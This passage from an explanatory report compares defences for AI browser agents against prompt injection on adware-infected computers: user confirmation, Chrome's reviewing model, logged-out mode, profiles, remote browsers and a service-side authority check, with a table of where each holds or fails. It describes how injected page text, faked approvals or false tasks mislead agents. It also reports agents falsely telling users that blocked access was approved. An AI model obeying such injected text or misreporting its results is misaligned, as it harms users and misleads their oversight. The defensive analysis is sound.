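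LayerX doesn't describe the fix, so it could have been a confirmation request, new training or something else. The fix may have stopped only this puzzle. OpenAI has since closed Atlas, and it is unclear whether the fix carried over to the products that replaced it.

LayerX suggested that the agent ask the user before it copies data from a signed-in account. This would probably have stopped BioShocking, because a user who had asked for help with a puzzle would have little reason to allow access to a work repository. The attack came from an ordinary web page, which couldn't approve the request for the user.

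An extension can sometimes fake the user's approval, as the attacks on Claude in Chrome and Dispatch showed. Confirmation therefore depends on the browser accurately reporting whether the user approved, and works best when the request appears somewhere adware can't reach.

The user also needs an accurate description of what they are approving. If an altered page leads the agent to mistake a sharing button for something harmless, as LayerX did with Claude, the agent's question will contain the same mistake. People who get too many questions tend to stop reading them, and an agent that asked before every click would save the user little work. Iqbal's approach reduces the number of questions by asking only about third-party elements.

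### Chrome's checks on its agent

Google's design for agents in Chrome adds a check that doesn't involve the user. As Nikolić and colleagues summarise it, a second model reviews each action the agent proposes. This model receives no web content, so text on a page can't influence it directly. The browser also restricts the agent to sites relevant to the task and hides frames that come from unrelated origins.

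If adware adds an instruction to the headphone shop's page telling the agent to change the user's email settings, the second model should flag it as unrelated to buying headphones. The agent may not be allowed on the email site anyway. The $95 offer is harder to catch because the user did ask to buy headphones. The second model would need access to the cheaper price or a spending limit set by the user.

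As Iqbal points out, the restriction on frames doesn't cover text that a script writes into the main page, which is how ad injectors have usually worked. Gemini in Chrome could read frames from other sites in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, so the restriction may also not apply everywhere.

The second model can judge an action only against the task it receives. If an extension could supply a false task, as in the BragJack demonstrations on other companies' agents, the second model might approve the wrong actions because they match that task.

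### Giving the agent less to misuse

A misled agent does less damage if it can't get into the user's accounts. Atlas had a logged-out mode for this purpose. In a statement quoted by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, OpenAI said that ChatGPT in this mode wouldn't use existing cookies or log in to any account without the user's specific approval. For sensitive sites, Atlas also had a "watch mode", which Fortune (2025) said was meant to keep the user aware and in control. Willison complained that the main defence seemed to be expecting users to watch the agent all the time.

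A logged-out agent can still read a false price, pass on a misleading recommendation, or type an address from the chat into a hidden field. But it can't approve access to an account it isn't signed in to, so the attacks in Hossen's study would not have worked. The protection depends on the browser keeping the user's cookies from the agent, and OpenAI's descriptions don't address a browser that other software has altered.

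However, many useful tasks need a login. A logged-out agent can compare flights but can't check the user's booking. Users who need the agent to be logged in can at least give it a narrow task. In a later article, Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI advises users to give specific instructions and avoid phrases like "take whatever action is needed".

A separate browser profile can stop an ad-injecting extension in the user's everyday profile from altering the agent's pages. Each Chrome profile has its own cookies and extensions, so a user could create one for the agent, install nothing else in it and sign in only to the accounts the agent needs. This fails if the extension is also in the new profile, for example because Chrome's sync feature copied it there or company policy installs it everywhere.

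Separate profiles do little against installed programs. All profiles normally use the same proxy settings and trusted root certificates, so a local proxy can intercept the agent's traffic too. They also run in the same browser program, and some adware loads its code into that program. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas release notes* show that Atlas had profiles, but a profile only determines which cookies and settings the agent starts with. The agent can still misuse any account that is signed in on that profile.

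A remote browser protects the page much better because the user's adware can't reach it. If the user asks for the cheapest headphones, the agent sees the shop's own price and no panel added by adware.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three parts of a browser agent: the window where the user types, the browser that loads the pages and the service that runs the model. In a server-side agent, the browser and the service run on other machines, but the user still types the task and reads the answer on their own computer. If they do this in an ordinary browser tab, an extension may be able to change the task or the answer, as in any other AI chat.

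A remote browser therefore protects the page but not the task or the approval. It also lacks the user's logins, and adware may be able to read any password the user types for it through a browser window on the infected computer. For tasks that need no login, such as comparing prices, a remote browser is probably the best choice for someone who suspects their computer has adware but can't remove it yet.

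### Checking the request at the service

Hossen puts the check in the website that receives the agent's requests. Before the agent starts, the website gets a short list of what the user's task allows, which Hossen calls the authority envelope. The website compares each request with the envelope and rejects any that it doesn't allow. For example, the agent can give an outside program access to an account only if the envelope names both the program and the account. It can send billing events to an outside address only if the envelope contains that exact address.

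The check did not change how often the agents fell for the injected note. In all 70 attack runs with the check, the agent sent the unauthorised request and the service rejected it. Some agents tried again, so the service rejected 103 requests in total. The action went through in all 73 runs where the user had authorised it.

The check also blocked every attempt by Claude Haiku 4.5 to approve an account other than the one the user had named. A looser envelope that specified only the outside program would have allowed these attempts.

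In return, the user has to be more specific. If the task is "complete any pending setup", the envelope is empty, and the service rejects even a legitimate address that the agent found on the page. In Hossen's tests, a simple program worked out the envelope from two fixed forms of task. Ordinary requests vary far more, so a practical version would have to interpret them and would sometimes get them wrong.

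Hossen's check protects only the actions a service has chosen to cover, and it might not help with the headphones. The shop could refuse an order that didn't match the user's request, but the $95 pair comes from another seller, which has no obvious reason to turn down the sale.

The check doesn't require the page to be genuine, because the service never uses the page. This makes it the most promising of these defences for a computer with adware. But Hossen assumes that the attacker can't alter "the user's task, the agent's prompt, the model, the browser, or the network". Adware may be able to alter several of these, and Hossen didn't test this.

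Hossen says the envelope has to reach the service from the user's side, through a channel that page content can't write to. On a computer with adware, the adware must not be able to write to that channel either. If the user typed the task into an altered page, the service might enforce a task the user never gave. A company that runs agents on its own applications could send the envelope from its own servers, so those applications may be the easiest place to start.

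The service also has to detect when an agent is using the session. A script acting in the session without an agent might look like the user, and the check wouldn't apply to it. Hossen mentions that for some actions the comparison could instead run in the agent's browser, which would be simpler for websites but would again depend on that browser being sound.

Finally, the user needs to get the result directly from the service. In two of the 53 runs in which the service blocked an access approval, the agent reported that access had been approved.

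### How each defence fares against the three footholds

No one has published a test of any of these defences on a computer with real adware, so the marks below are judgements based on each design, its stated limits and the attacks described earlier. "Holds" means the foothold can't reach what the defence relies on, and "fails" means it can. "Untested" means the researchers excluded the case or didn't address it, and the design alone doesn't show whether the defence would hold.

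| Defence | Extension | Local proxy | Code inside the browser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseSafe | Partly holds: scans added text, but misses some attacks and ordinary false offers | Partly holds: scans altered pages in the same way | Untested: assumes that the agent's own software is sound |
| Untrusted Content Masking | Untested: excludes a compromised browser and scripts that rewrite the page | Untested: assumes that the page comes from an honest site owner | Untested: excludes a compromised browser |
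| INTACT | Untested: doesn't yet trace content from extensions | Untested: trusts the site's responses as they arrive | Untested: assumes an uncompromised browser |
| WebMCP-Phalanx | Untested: excludes extensions | Untested: covers only scripts on the page | Untested: relies on the browser to issue credentials |
| User confirmation | Partly holds: works if the extension can't reach the request | Untested: may depend on whether the request passes through the proxy | Fails: the browser that asks the question is itself altered |
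| Chrome's agent design | Partly holds: reviews actions separately, but shows the agent text added to the main page | Untested: the reviewing model doesn't read pages, but the agent does | Fails: Chrome's threat model excludes code that other programs load into it |
| Logged-out mode | Partly holds: protects accounts, but not the page or the answer | Partly holds: protects accounts, but not the page or the answer | Untested: relies on the browser to withhold cookies |
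| Separate profile | Holds if the extension isn't in that profile | Fails: profiles normally share proxy settings and trusted roots | Fails: all profiles run in the same program |
| Remote browser | Partly holds: protects the page, but not a task or answer in a local tab | Partly holds: protects the page, but not chat traffic that the proxy can decrypt | Partly holds: protects the page, but not what the local browser sends or shows |
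| Hossen's check at the service | Untested: should hold if the extension can't change the envelope | Untested: should hold if the envelope doesn't pass through the proxy | Untested: should hold if the envelope doesn't come from that browser |
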